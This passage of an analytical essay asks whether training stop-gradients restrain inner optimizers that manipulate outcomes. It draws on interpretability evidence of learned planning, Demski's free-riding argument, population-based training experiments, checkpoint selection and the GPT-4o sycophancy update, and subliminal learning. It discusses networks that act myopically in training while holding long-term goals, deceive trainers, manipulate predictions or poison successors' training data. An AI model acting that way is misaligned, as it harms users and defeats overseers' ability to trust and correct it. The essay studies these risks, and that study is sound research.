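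The argument works only if the network's many small decisions share a purpose that carries over to new kinds of action, and they might not. Gradient descent can tune how a network allocates its attention without the network representing what the attention is for. The argument is more convincing for a network that already chooses its calculations by predicting how useful they will be.

In the comments, a critic objected that gradients don't pass through the data distribution. Write $L_\mu(m)$ for the loss of predictor $m$ on the data that arise when people use predictor $\mu$. A scheming predictor would minimize $L_\mu(\mu)$, but the critic argued that training favors something closer to a low value of

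$$L^*(\mu) = L_\mu(\mu) - \min_m L_\mu(m),$$

which is how much worse $\mu$ does than the best predictor for the same data. In the oracle example, this is just the penalty for inaccuracy, $(p - f(p))^2$, which is 0.04 for announcing 1 and 0 for announcing 0.6. Making the world more predictable earns nothing, because it helps every rival predictor equally.

The post's author replied that they had assumed a fixed data set. On fixed data the subtracted term is a constant, so $L^*$ and the ordinary loss rank networks in the same order, and both give a scheming predictor the same score as an honest one with the same outputs. The author also doubted that $L^*$ is safe to minimize, since a predictor could reduce it to zero by making the world so random that no prediction beats any other.

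The critic's other objection is harder to answer. A network could also get a low loss by recognizing when it is in training, predicting well there, and crashing or displaying a picture of a paperclip everywhere else. Hardly anyone expects training to produce such a network. Premise 3 gives no more reason to expect a planner than a network that crashes, so the case for a planner has to come from the arguments about simplicity and generality. Those arguments would be much weaker if networks never learned to search.

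### Do trained networks search?

Designers built the tree search into TreeQN, but researchers have since found search, or something close to it, in networks that nobody designed to search. In all of these cases the search serves a goal that training rewarded, so they are evidence about whether networks can predict and choose, but not direct evidence about whether a network can value a consequence that training ignored.

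The best evidence comes from Sokoban, a puzzle in which a player pushes boxes onto targets and a wrong push can make the level unsolvable. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) studied an agent with no built-in model of the game. They count an agent as planning if it forms plans, evaluates them by predicting their consequences and lets them influence its actions. By applying simple classifiers to the agent's activations, they could predict where it would later push each box. The plans became more accurate when the researchers made the agent wait before moving, and in some levels it appeared to drop a route that turned out to be blocked.

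They then changed the plans directly. In levels designed with a short route and a long one, they altered the activations to make the agent plan the long route. At the network's last layer, this worked in 98.8% of attempts for the agent's own route and 80.6% for a box's route, compared with 27.8% and 4.1% for random alterations of similar size.

Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, worked out much of the mechanism in a network of the same design. Some parts of its memory, which they call path channels, mark the direction a box will move from each square. Learned weights extend these paths step by step, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. Obstacles produce negative values that travel back along a path and erase its last few steps, so that an alternative can form. Where paths conflict, the one with the stronger activation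 suppresses the others. Erasing the contents of the 59 path channels reduced the share of levels solved by 57.6%, while erasing those of 37 other channels reduced it by 10.5%.

This network comes close to meeting the definition of an inner optimizer, since it builds candidate plans, discards bad ones and acts on the one it selects. It is less clear that it has a separate objective that could be redirected to a different goal, because the preference for reaching targets seems to be spread through the same weights that build the paths.

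Evidence from language models is more mixed. *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (2025) recounts the best-known case, in which Lindsey and colleagues asked Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku to complete a rhyming couplet whose first line ended in "grab it". The model's line ended in "rabbit". When they suppressed the internal features associated with "rabbit", the line ended in "habit" instead.

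*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) requires that a model's internal representation of a future word cause the model to write that word and shape the words before it to fit. This is a stricter test than whether the future word can be read from the model's activations. For example, given "Someone who handles financial records is", a model should write "an" because "accountant" is coming. Among the Qwen-3 models tested, which had 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, only the largest did this reliably. Switching off features for the planned word made the models that had succeeded worse at choosing "an". On couplets, the models often identified a rhyme early but seldom shaped the line to reach it.

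Models often represent information without using it. Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, could decode the coming rhyme from activations at the line break in large models from three families. They then replaced those activations with ones from a couplet with a different rhyme. In Gemma-3-27B this switched the rhyme up to 63% of the time. In every other model they tested, including one with 70 billion parameters, it had almost no effect. Those models kept relying on the last word of the first line and apparently didn't use the information at the line break. *What's the plan?* (2026), however, reports planning in 23 open models, some as small as one billion parameters, so there is still some disagreement about how common planning is.

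Decoding can also mislead because a decoder may recover a model's alternatives even if the model didn't search by computing their consequences. *Before the Choice* (2026) points out that the model may merely encode facts about its environment, or the decoder itself may have learned to reconstruct the alternatives.

Theory gives some reason to expect longer searches in deeper networks. *Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search* (2026) constructs a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, that searches a graph and can look ahead $1 + 2^{k-3}$ steps with $k$ layers, or 9 steps with 6 layers and 129 with 10. It also proves that gradient-based training can reach this construction, given suitably chosen worked examples. A model that writes out its reasoning before answering can compare options in the text, so it doesn't need to fit the search into its hidden activations.

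Research on chess suggests caution in inferring what a network will do from what it predicts. Leela Chess Zero is a chess engine whose network can play strongly without external search. In 2024, Jenner and colleagues found that this network represents later moves in a winning line and uses them to choose its next move. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, then collected 8,648 puzzles in which the correct move was the network's first choice at some intermediate layer but not in its final output. The look-ahead was working in these puzzles too, and in 97% of them, the part of the network that estimates winning chances rated the position after the correct move above the position after the move the network chose.

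The late layers had shifted towards safer play, and most of the rejected moves involved a sacrifice. When Sandmann and colleagues altered the activations to reduce the influence of the opponent's threats on the network's choice of move, it solved 71.7% of the puzzles. So the network had found the winning continuation, but a usually helpful preference for safer play had overridden it. Similarly, finding a model of drivers' reactions inside a traffic forecaster would not show whether the forecaster uses it to choose its forecasts. To find out, researchers would have to change that model and see whether the forecasts change, and in which direction.

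## Does gradient descent remove an optimizer that pays now to gain later?

A network that steers outcomes usually has to give a worse answer somewhere to do so. The worse answer contributes to the gradient on the parameters that produced it, but any benefit that arrives through a path blocked by a stop-gradient does not. So a stop-gradient may restrain an inner optimizer indirectly, because training corrects a worse answer given for later benefit as it would any other mistake. This is probably the best argument that stop-gradients bind optimizers inside a network, and Demski gave an early version of it in *Partial Agency*.

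### Who gets the credit for an easier question

Suppose a network answers questions one at a time, and its first answer can make the second question easier. A pattern in the network, meaning a group of parameters that together produce a habit, distorts the first answer. This raises the loss on the first question by 0.1 and lowers the loss on the second by 0.5, so the total loss falls by 0.4.

The gradient on the second question strengthens whatever helped the network answer it, which may not be the pattern that made the question easy. Demski compares the other patterns to parasites because they benefit from the manipulation without helping to sustain it. If the manipulative pattern receives a share $s$ of the later credit, its net credit is $0.5s - 0.1$, which is positive only if $s$ is more than a fifth. In general, the share has to exceed the credit the pattern loses earlier divided by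 the total later credit.

| Patterns that share the later credit equally | Manipulator's share | Manipulator's net credit | Net credit of each free rider |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | +0.40 | none present |
| 2 | 0.5 | +0.15 | +0.25 |
| 5 | 0.2 | 0 | +0.10 |
| 10 | 0.1 | −0.05 | +0.05 |

With ten patterns, the manipulator shrinks, while the free riders and the patterns that answer the first question honestly grow. Eventually the manipulation stops, and the easy questions stop too. The network's total loss is then 0.4 higher for each pair of questions. Demski describes this as the network failing to coordinate with itself, which he considers a good thing in a predictor.

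The bookkeeping is partly a metaphor, because gradient descent computes a separate derivative for each parameter rather than dividing a fixed amount of credit among them. But when several patterns push an answer in the same direction, the error disappears sooner, so each pattern grows less than it would alone.

We can write down a simple case exactly. Let $m$, between 0 and 1, be the strength of the manipulation, and let $e$ be how well the network exploits an easy question. The manipulation costs $0.1m$ on the first question and saves $0.5me$ on the second. The second question enters the program as data, so the software treats its easiness as a constant and computes

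$$0.1 - 0.5\,m\,\frac{\partial e}{\partial m}.$$

If different parameters control manipulation and exploitation, the last factor is zero. Descent then reduces $m$ to zero, even though a higher $m$ would lower the total loss whenever $e$ is above 0.2. If one parameter controls both, so that $e = m$, the result is $0.1 - 0.5m$, and training strengthens the habit only when $m$ is above 0.2. A weaker habit fades even though no other pattern shares its credit. It would survive only if something else, such as chance or a side effect of abilities that training rewards, first raised $m$ above 0.2. Demski left open whether anyone could formalize his argument for supervised learning in general.

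*The Credit Assignment Problem* (Demski, 2019) describes how parasites caused trouble in learning classifier systems, an older kind of AI that John Holland began investigating in the 1970s. These systems consisted of small procedures that paid one another in a virtual currency. A procedure that produced a good output received money and passed some back to the procedures that had activated it. The parasites were procedures that grew rich by activating useful ones without really contributing anything.

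Backpropagation avoids this problem by computing how much each step contributed to the result, but only along paths that the software has recorded. Free riding therefore weakens manipulation across a blocked path, but planning within a single answer still gets full credit. Reinforcement learning also credits earlier actions for later rewards, so a chess agent that wins because it gave up a pawn gets credit for the sacrifice. For such an agent, the free-riding argument applies only to effects after the episode ends.

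### The same argument for Solomonoff induction

Rohin Shah suggested in the comments on *Partial Agency* that all this happens because training treats data points as independent samples, so the learning algorithm can't represent how one answer influences the next question. Demski disagreed because he thought he could make the same argument about Solomonoff induction, which doesn't assume independence. Solomonoff induction is an idealized prediction method that uses every computable hypothesis. It starts by giving more weight to hypotheses with shorter programs, then multiplies each hypothesis's weight by the probability it assigned to what happened.

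Suppose one hypothesis, the manipulator, has 99% of the weight and uses its influence to make later events easy to predict. To do this, it must distort some of its predictions, and each time it does, it gives the actual outcome a probability of 0.45. A second hypothesis, the parasite, has the remaining 1%. It gives those outcomes a probability of 0.5 and predicts the easy events equally well. The manipulator's weight relative to the parasite's falls by 10% with each distorted prediction, so the parasite has overtaken it after 44 of them. Solomonoff induction updates a hypothesis's weight based only on its predictions, regardless of how much influence it had when it made them. The manipulator therefore gains no advantage over the parasite by making events easy to predict, and eventually has too little weight to keep doing it.

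Demski later described a kind of manipulation that escapes this. A hypothesis gains no relative weight by making the world easier for every hypothesis to predict, but it gains a lot by bringing about an event that only it predicts. If the manipulator takes the same loss as before, then gives the surprising event a probability of 0.9 while its rivals give it 0.1, its relative weight grows about eightfold each round. The combined predictions may get worse, since the manipulator gains most from events to which the rest of the system assigns low probability.

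In Demski's example, a predictor weighs many hypotheses against each other, and hypotheses influence events by writing messages in diagnostic logs that people read. He cautioned that the result may not carry over to gradient descent, which adjusts a single network. Still, the example shows that free riding protects against manipulation only when other patterns can exploit the gain.

### When one structure collects all the credit

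Demski's first reservation about applying his argument to inner optimizers was that an inner optimizer might be such an exception. Other patterns may lack the information to take advantage of an intelligent strategy. Then all the gradients would feed through one coherent structure. This case is the top row of the table, where manipulation has a net gain of 0.40.

The gradient on the second question strengthens the planner because the planner answers that question well, but it does not reward the manipulation. The gradient on the first question still penalizes the planner's tendency to give a worse answer there. If training can adjust that tendency separately, it can remove the manipulation and keep the planner.

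Wei Dai and Hubinger discussed this possibility in 2019. They agreed that population-based training could reward gains across episodes directly, but disagreed about ordinary gradient descent. Hubinger found it quite plausible that gradient descent would produce networks that optimize for later episodes, because such networks might be simpler or easier to find. Dai wondered whether such networks could be local optima, points where no small parameter change lowers the loss on the current episode.

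On reflection, Dai thought such an optimizer was unlikely to survive. A far-sighted network would probably have parameters that control how much weight it gives later episodes, such as a discount rate or a planning horizon. Reducing that weight slightly would slightly improve its performance on the present episode, so gradient descent should keep reducing it until the network optimizes only for the present episode.

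Hubinger replied that current reinforcement learning relies on a strict episode boundary. Within an episode, a discount factor reduces the value of a reward for each step of delay, but none applies between episodes. He thought that if an agent's actions can affect later episodes, as they might for a robot that works in the same building every day, the natural generalization was for the agent to keep applying its usual discount past the boundary.

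An example shows why this is hard to correct. With a discount factor of 0.9, an agent values a reward ten steps away at about 35% of its size. If it can give up 0.1 of reward now to gain 0.5 ten steps later, it values the later reward at about 0.17 and accepts. When both steps fall within one episode, the trade adds 0.4 to the undiscounted total reward. If the episode ends before the later reward arrives, the agent loses 0.1 in the current episode.

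Training could make the agent refuse the trade by lowering its discount factor below about 0.85, but the agent would then refuse the same trade within episodes too. If nine out of ten such trades fall within an episode, the change saves 0.1 on one of them and gives up 0.4 on each of the other nine. The agent would get more reward if it learned where episodes end instead. Gradient descent seems able to teach it this if its inputs reveal the boundary and it often loses reward by ignoring it.

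Dai answered that he had mainly been thinking of an oracle trained by supervised learning, which wouldn't necessarily have several steps in an episode. He also asked why developers couldn't set the discount factor to zero. Doing so wouldn't harm an oracle that answers isolated questions, but it would keep an agent from learning to plan, which its training is supposed to teach. Dai's argument is therefore fairly strong for oracles and much weaker for agents trained on long tasks. He added that an inner objective could go wrong in so many ways that researchers should probably look for a general solution instead of preventing each failure separately.

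### Simpler networks and finite training

Hubinger's appeal to simplicity is about which networks training finds in the first place. In the comments on *Partial Agency*, he argued that an algorithm that optimizes through every available route may be simpler than one that ignores some of them. For example, "keep the traffic moving" is a shorter goal than "keep the traffic moving until midnight". He also pointed out that a far-sighted agent can look myopic in training if it discounts the future or deceives its trainers.

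Simplicity may not always favor the less restricted algorithm. On historical data, an oracle that reports its belief can stop once it has computed a probability, while one that seeks the best score also has to represent that goal and compare possible announcements. Hubinger's argument seems stronger for an agent that already needs a planner, since applying the planner to later episodes may add very little complexity.

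Demski agreed that manipulators might be significantly simpler, but said that if training penalizes manipulation, they eventually lose, however common they were at the start. In practice training is finite, so they might still be around at the end.

In Solomonoff induction, each extra bit of program length halves a hypothesis's initial weight, so a manipulator whose program is 20 bits shorter than an honest rival's starts with about a million times the weight. If it loses 10% of its relative weight each time it manipulates, the rival overtakes it after 132 manipulations. That takes about 132,000 questions if only one in a thousand offers an opportunity to manipulate. If the manipulator never manipulates during training and predicts as well as its rival, its advantage doesn't shrink.

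Shah had a more basic doubt about relying on these incentives. He argued that once a model can reason, it can recognize the routes that training ignored, and that it should start using them if it is trying to maximize something simple about the whole future. Demski replied that he was claiming only that training can encourage restricted optimization while the rules of the game remain intact. He compared a model that breaks those rules to humans, who changed the rules under which evolution had produced them.

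### Reactions during training and after deployment

All of these arguments depend on whether the network's answers have effects during training. The earlier oracle's announcement $p$, for example, gives an event the probability $0.3 + 0.5p$. Announcing 1 instead of the honest 0.6 adds 0.04 to its loss through inaccuracy and removes 0.08 through lower uncertainty, both on the same question, but the gradient calculation again includes only the 0.04 increase.

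If people react to announcements during training, squared error gives an average gradient of $2(1 - 0.8) = 0.4$. One step of size 0.1 lowers the announcement to 0.96, and further steps keep lowering it until it reaches 0.6. The free-riding argument and Dai's argument both apply here, because the network incurs extra loss during training. Simplicity might give a manipulative network a head start, but Demski expects it to lose in the limit. His first reservation still applies if a single structure both incurs the extra loss and benefits from the later gains.

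The gradient is weaker when the manipulation is subtler. For two outcomes and the quadratic score, Oesterheld and colleagues prove that the best-scoring announcement's error is at most the maximum slope of the reaction times the announcement's distance from 0.5. With the weaker reaction $0.48 + 0.2p$, the best-scoring announcement is about 0.63 and the true probability about 0.61, so the average gradient is only about 0.05. Training uses only individual outcomes, which are noisy. The average gradient is as large as its standard error after four outcomes for the oracle that announces 1, but only after about 340 with the weaker reaction.

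Even after a successful correction, it is uncertain what has changed inside the network. The update might have replaced the objective, changed the oracle's estimate of how people react, or taught the oracle an exception for questions of this kind. A network that understood its training might also choose some answers to influence how training changes it, so good answers alone would not show that its objective had changed.

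If people react only after deployment, the push never occurs. On the historical data in the earlier example, the score-seeking oracle and the honest one both announce 0.45, where the average gradient is zero. The score-seeker has given up nothing, so there is no sacrifice for free riders to avoid, and nothing makes descent shorten a horizon. Longer training on the same kind of data wouldn't change this.

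Treutlein and Hudson point out that steering outcomes has no advantage on historical data, so an oracle may never learn to do it. It is reasonable to hope so, but failing to reward steering is weaker protection than penalizing it. Without a penalty, what the oracle does after deployment depends on simplicity and the other biases that determine which of several equally accurate networks training finds.

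Fixed data can still penalize an oracle that wrongly believes it has influence. If the score-seeker expected people to react during training, it might announce 1 for an event that happens 45% of the time, and the average gradient would be 1.1. The critic who proposed measuring a predictor against its best rival made a related argument about networks that behave well only in training. Until such a network could recognize training perfectly, it would sometimes mistake training for deployment and distort a prediction without gaining anything. Descent would then weaken its planning.

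The critic was answering the argument that an unskilled planner wouldn't yet know how to do better than predict well, and that it would be deceptive once it was smart enough to understand its situation. The critic's reply is convincing if networks start trying to steer outcomes before they can tell whether steering will work. If the two abilities develop at the same time, there may be few mistakes to penalize. The penalty might also correct the network's belief about its influence without changing its objective.

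Demski's second reservation is that an inner optimizer may answer myopically in training while holding longer-term values. This applies even when outcomes react to the network's answers. Gradients depend on the answers a network gives, so training doesn't penalize a network for wanting to manipulate if it never takes an opportunity to do so.

If developers kept training an oracle after deployment, gradient descent would push against a score-seeker once people began to react to its predictions. Results for traffic forecasts would arrive within hours, so the correction could be quick. But if the oracle announced that a bank run was certain, depositors might withdraw their money before the first update.

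## Which other selection steps reward what the gradient ignores?

Gradient descent is only one of the steps that determine which network people use. Developers also run several versions of a training set-up and keep the best one, choose which checkpoint (a saved copy of a network's parameters) to release, and train new models on the outputs of old ones. A stop-gradient changes none of these comparisons. In the earlier example, a network accepts an extra loss of 0.1 on one question to save 0.5 on the next. Gradient descent tends to remove this habit, but anyone who compares total losses will prefer the network that has it.

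### Hidden and revealed incentives

*Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) reports early experiments that tested this in very small systems. "Auto-induced distributional shift" is the paper's term for a change in a learner's data caused by its own outputs. For example, a news recommender can become more accurate by predicting clicks better, or by driving away the readers whose clicks are hard to predict.

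They call an incentive for a behaviour "present" if the behaviour would improve the learner's performance. The incentive is "revealed" to a learner if, given enough capacity and training, that learner would pick up the behaviour more often than chance, and "hidden" otherwise. A learner "pursues" the incentive if it behaves that way. It may fail to pursue a revealed incentive because the network is too small, the training is too short, or it is unlucky.

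Under these definitions, a stop-gradient can hide an incentive but doesn't remove it, and changing the learning algorithm could reveal the incentive even if the loss stays the same.

### Two small tests

In a complicated environment, it is hard to tell a hidden incentive from a revealed one that the learner hasn't managed to exploit. Krueger and colleagues therefore built two tests so simple that a learner should pursue any incentive revealed to it.

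The first test uses supervised learning. The learner has no inputs and predicts two numbers, each drawn at random around zero, so the best prediction for both is 0. But if it predicts more than 0.5 for one of them, the other will be exactly 0 on the next step. With squared error, a prediction just above 0.5 adds about 0.25 to the current loss and removes the other number's entire variance from the next step's loss. The gradient leaves out this later reduction. A learner fails the test to the extent that it predicts above 0.5.

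The second test is a prisoner's dilemma in which the learner plays against its own previous move:

| Previous action | Reward for defecting now | Reward for cooperating now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected | −1/2 | −1 |
| Cooperated | 1/2 | 0 |

Defecting always adds 1/2 to the present reward and subtracts 1 from the next, so a learner that always cooperates earns 0 per step, while one that always defects earns −1/2. Krueger and colleagues set the discount rate to zero, so a learner trained this way should defect, and doing so passes the test. Cooperation fails the test because it sacrifices present reward for later reward.

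They then added population-based training as an outer loop. It trains many learners at once and, every $T$ steps, replaces the worst-scoring fifth with copies of learners from the best-scoring fifth. It also randomly adjusts settings such as the learning rate. Each learner's score was its performance on the last step of the interval.

Learners trained by gradient methods alone almost always passed both tests, but they often failed when population-based training was added as an outer loop with large populations. Failures were more common with larger populations, which contain more unusual learners, and with shorter intervals between selection steps, which allow more rounds of selection. The loss, the rewards and the discount rate were the same throughout.

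None of these learners is an inner optimizer. The policy in the second test is a single number that sets the probability of defecting, so it can't contain a plan. Selection produced behaviour that looks far-sighted, even though the learners do no reasoning. The experiments are good evidence that an outer loop can reward what the gradient ignores, but they don't test what such a loop would do to networks that can search.

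### Two ways to favour cooperation

Krueger and colleagues proposed two mechanisms and ran a separate experiment on each.

One reason the outer loop can reward cooperation is that it works on a longer time-scale. If it scores a learner after several steps, a learner that cooperated earlier in the interval benefits from having done so. One experiment isolated this effect by replacing population-based training with an outer loop that maximized total reward over the last $T$ steps with a gradient method. Cooperation then appeared only when $T$ was greater than 1.

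Population-based training produced cooperation even at $T = 1$, where each score covers a single step. The paper attributes this to a correlation between a learner's current policy and the state it is in. A learner that cooperates now probably cooperated on the previous step too, so it tends to be in the state with higher payoffs. Selection compares total scores and can't separate the effect of the present action from that of the inherited state.

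In their example, five cooperating learners each earn 0. One switches to defecting and earns 1/2, so selection replaces one of the others with a copy of it. On the next step, the copy earns 1/2 because it defects where its predecessor cooperated, but the original faces its own earlier defection and earns −1/2. If we carry the example one step further, both defectors face defection and earn −1/2 while the three cooperators earn 0, so selection starts replacing the defectors.

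To test the correlation without any outer loop, they used Q-learning, again with a discount rate of zero. Q-learning keeps an estimate of the reward for each action and usually takes the action with the higher estimate. If both rows of the table were equally common, the estimates would be 0 for defecting and −1/2 for cooperating, and the learner would defect. But once a learner switches to defecting, its earlier defections soon reduce its rewards, which lowers its estimate for defecting until cooperating looks about as good. In 3 of the 5 runs they show first, the learner kept cooperating 80 to 90% of the time.

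This result is fragile. In a larger set of 30 runs, which included those five, 10 failed. The experiment also required giving the learner an artificial memory of a bad result from defecting and starting it in the state that follows cooperation. Without this setup, it always learned to defect. The failures persisted in runs of 50,000 steps, so a discount rate of zero doesn't guarantee myopic behaviour, but the experiment provides little evidence about how often an ordinary training run would fail.

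### A simulated recommender

Krueger and colleagues also simulated a news service with ten types of user and ten types of article. The recommender is a small network trained to predict which article a user will click. Whenever it shows a user an article, that type of user becomes more interested in similar articles. How much the article interests users also affects how likely they are to return.

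The rules of this simulation make the readership drift under any training method, but population-based training increased the drift. With 20 recommenders, selected for accuracy every ten steps, accuracy rose faster, the mix of users changed faster, and users' interests changed both faster and more overall. After a few hundred steps, the readership typically consisted of a single type of user.

The extra drift appeared only among recommenders with accuracy above 60%. Below that, population-based training caused less drift than ordinary training, so perhaps only fairly capable learners can exploit the incentive. The findings held across a range of settings, as long as the users started out evenly mixed and the readership could change faster than individual interests.

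### Moving learners between environments

Krueger and colleagues tried to fix this with context swapping, in which the learners rotate through separate copies of the environment. A learner that sacrifices present reward moves to another copy before the benefit arrives, and the next learner collects it. By design, this creates the free riders of Demski's argument, but here they are rival learners rather than patterns inside one network. If there are more learners than steps between rounds of selection, no learner returns to the same copy before selection acts.

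Context swapping reduced failures in both tests to nearly the level of plain learners and kept every Q-learning run from settling into mostly cooperating. But cooperation still reached 20% with ten learners and selection after every step.

In the recommender, the method had no significant effect on the drift under population-based training, and without population-based training it mainly slowed learning. Krueger and colleagues think the method doesn't suit this environment because the copies of the environment diverge as each recommender changes its own readers, and the best predictions for one readership may be wrong for another. If so, a recommender can't easily benefit from a readership that another recommender has narrowed. The method also needs several environments that don't affect one another. A developer could perhaps rotate recommenders among groups of users, but couldn't do the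 same with an oracle that predicts a run on a particular bank, because there is only one such bank.

### Credit through the score itself

An output's effect on its own outcome can regain credit without any outer loop, depending on how the training method estimates the gradient. With backpropagation, the software differentiates the loss while the observed outcome stays fixed. With a policy gradient, the oracle draws its announcement at random, and training makes announcements that scored well more likely. If $\pi_\theta(p)$ is the probability of announcing $p$, and $\ell(p,y)$ is the loss after outcome $y$, descent uses

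$$\ell(p,y)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(p).$$

The average of this quantity is the gradient of $\mathbb{E}_{p\sim\pi_\theta}[L(p,f(p))]$, the expected loss including people's reaction. The software never differentiates $f$, and the developer doesn't need to know $f$. The reaction affects which outcomes occur, and so which announcements score well.

In the earlier example, where the event has probability $0.3 + 0.5p$, suppose the oracle announces 0.55 half the time and 0.65 the other half. Its average loss is 0.245 when it announces 0.55 and 0.235 when it announces 0.65, so a policy gradient makes 0.65 more likely. But the true probability after announcing 0.65 is only 0.625, so backpropagation would lower that announcement. If the oracle can keep trying slightly higher values, the policy gradient leads it to 1, the performative optimum. Individual outcomes are noisy, so the gap between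 the two average losses is as large as its standard error only after about 235 announcements of each, but training can easily involve far more.

Treutlein and Hudson note that learning a separate estimate of each announcement's score, then choosing the announcement with the best estimate, has the same result. A discount rate of zero doesn't help, since the effect occurs within a single step. They also mention a variant called decoupled approval, which samples the action the system takes independently of the action it receives feedback on. The action taken may still influence the feedback, but training no longer credits it for doing so. This method can be used where backpropagation isn't available.

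Hyperparameter search can also reward effects that the gradient ignores. Developers train networks with different learning rates, architectures or algorithms and keep whichever gets the lowest total loss. If one algorithm settles at the honest announcement of 0.6 and another at 1, their losses are 0.24 and 0.20, so developers keep the second. The comparison can also reward effects that cross steps, because the total loss includes how an early output affected later ones. Free riding inside a network doesn't prevent this, because developers keep or discard the whole network, including both its manipulative patterns and its free riders.

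An ordinary search over settings exerts weaker selection pressure than population-based training, as Krueger and colleagues point out. The search influences the parameters only through the settings, while population-based training copies the parameters directly, many times in one run.

### Choosing which model to release

Developers make a similar comparison when they choose a checkpoint. In the earlier example, the honest oracle and the score-seeker have the same loss on historical data. If the developers test both on live users, the honest oracle gets an average loss of 0.24 and the score-seeker gets 0.20. With about 400 live predictions from each, this gap is roughly twice its standard error. A developer who releases the checkpoint with the lower loss would therefore choose the score-seeker, even though gradient descent did not favor it.

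AI companies choose models partly by how users react to them. On Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard, users vote between the answers of two anonymous models. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that Meta had privately tested 27 variants there before releasing Llama 4. The researchers also submitted their own models. Two variants of one model, both strong on internal tests, scored 1059 and 1097. Two identical checkpoints scored 1052 and 1069, a gap within the margin of error, so picking the top-scoring variant partly rewards luck. It also rewards whatever sways voters, whether or not the training loss included it.

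In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made the model flatter users, validate their doubts and urge impulsive actions. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) reports that some expert testers had felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the company launched the update because real users seemed to like it in small trials comparing models. OpenAI began withdrawing it days later. The update's training had also included a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, so two steps in the same pipeline favoured the same effect on users, and the case doesn't show how much the release decision contributed by itself.

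Safety tests can become part of selection too. The blogger nostalgebraist criticized the testing of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 on these grounds in *nostalgebraist's shortform*. If a company tests many snapshots, uses the results to guide training and releases a snapshot once it passes enough tests, the process guarantees that the released model will pass. Passing is then weaker evidence of alignment, because a model that behaves well only in situations like the tests would also pass. The criticism is weaker when testers keep looking for new failures instead of repeating a fixed set of tests, although enough rounds of selection could eventually make that method less reliable too.

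A single choice among checkpoints can't shape a network as much as thousands of gradient steps can. Picking one of 27 variants supplies less than five bits of information, too little to build a complicated strategy. The choice can only favour something training has already produced. If one network in a thousand steered its outcomes, the chance of finding any among 27 independent candidates would be under 3%. But if simplicity makes such networks common, as Hubinger suspects, one live comparison could be enough to select one.

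### Outputs that become training data

Models also affect their successors by supplying training data. Some image generators offer four pictures for each request, users pick their favourite, and the favourites end up in data sets used to train later models. Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024) analysed this loop in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*. Each new model learns to imitate the chosen outputs, without access to the rejected ones or any measure of what users like.

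Let $p_t(x)$ be the probability that the model of generation $t$ produces output $x$, and let $r(x)$ measure how much users like it. If users choose among very many candidates and the next model imitates their choices perfectly, then

$$p_{t+1}(x) = p_t(x)\,\frac{e^{r(x)}}{\mathbb{E}_{y\sim p_t}[e^{r(y)}]}.$$

After $t$ rounds, each output's original probability has been multiplied by a factor proportional to $e^{t\,r(x)}$. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model directly on a measure of what people prefer, gives the same result if its penalty for moving away from the original model shrinks as $1/t$. If one kind of answer starts at 10% of outputs and its $r$ is 1 higher than every other kind's, its share reaches 69% after three rounds and 94% after five. Each round's gradient calculation treats the data as fixed, but the sequence of rounds still maximizes the users'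 preferences.

Real loops are less extreme. Ferbach and colleagues show that mixing in real data at every round keeps the model within a bounded distance of its starting point, although the outputs still become more popular than at the start. *Curated Synthetic Data Doesn't Have to Collapse* (Falahati, Mohammadi Amiri and colleagues, 2026) shows that when users have two conflicting preferences, the model settles, under certain conditions, on a stable mixture instead of a single favourite. When the preferences overlap very little, each one's share of the outputs is close to the share of choices based on it.

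A model's outputs can also carry traits that nobody selected or noticed. In subliminal learning, which Cloud and colleagues first reported in 2025, a "teacher" model with a preference, such as a love of owls, writes sequences of numbers. A "student" model trained on those numbers often picks up the preference, even when researchers filter out everything else. Cloud and colleagues argue that when the two models start from the same parameters, a gradient step towards the teacher's outputs also moves the student towards the teacher in other respects.

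Researchers disagree about how robust subliminal learning is. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) found in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* that it depends heavily on LoRA, a method that saves compute by training only a small add-on to the network, and that it disappeared when they trained all the parameters. It also depended on the system prompt (the standing instructions given to a model). In one case, a student named wolves in 50.4% of its answers when the test used the same system prompt as training, and in 12.9% when the system prompt was empty. The rate before training was 8.9%.

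Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, did find the effect when training all the parameters of a small model. They also found a usually much weaker effect between models with different starting parameters, training data, sizes and architectures. In one family of models, 97% of students that shared the teacher's base model developed a stronger preference than any comparison student, and the median increase among them was 35.3 percentage points. When the starting parameters and the order of the training data both differed, the figures were 19% and 0.8 points.

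Filtering the content may not block this route. *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (2026) reports that preferences also pass through faithful paraphrases of ordinary text. In its experiments, which used the same model as teacher and student, a preference for dolphins rose by 19.1 points when the text was unrelated to it and by 18.1 points when the text contradicted it. *Towards Identifying the Dataset Biases Causing Phantom Transfer* (2026) describes earlier work by Draganov and colleagues in which biases crossed between model families through a set of concise answers, and none of the defences tried could reliably detect them. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026) calls such effects "covert influence".

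Subliminal learning by itself transmits traits without selecting among them. A love of owls passes to the student whether or not it helps anything, and no teacher in these experiments planned to pass it on. Selection occurs when developers reuse some models' outputs more than others', because any trait that travels with the preferred outputs also spreads. A model that understood this could also choose its outputs for their effect on a successor. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) on its model Claude Mythos Preview lists poisoning the training data of future models as one of six main risk pathways. The company uses that model heavily to generate data, among other things, but judged the overall risk from all pathways very low.

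### Faults of the training objective and of the inner objective

Long-range behaviour can therefore arise whether or not a selection step rewards it. Hubinger distinguished the two cases in the comments on *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes* (Dai, 2019). If a network comes to optimize across episodes under something like population-based training, which rewards performance across episodes, he calls it a failure of outer alignment, meaning that the training objective was wrong. If this happens under ordinary supervised or reinforcement learning, he calls it a failure of inner alignment, meaning that the network's inner objective differs from the one it was trained on.

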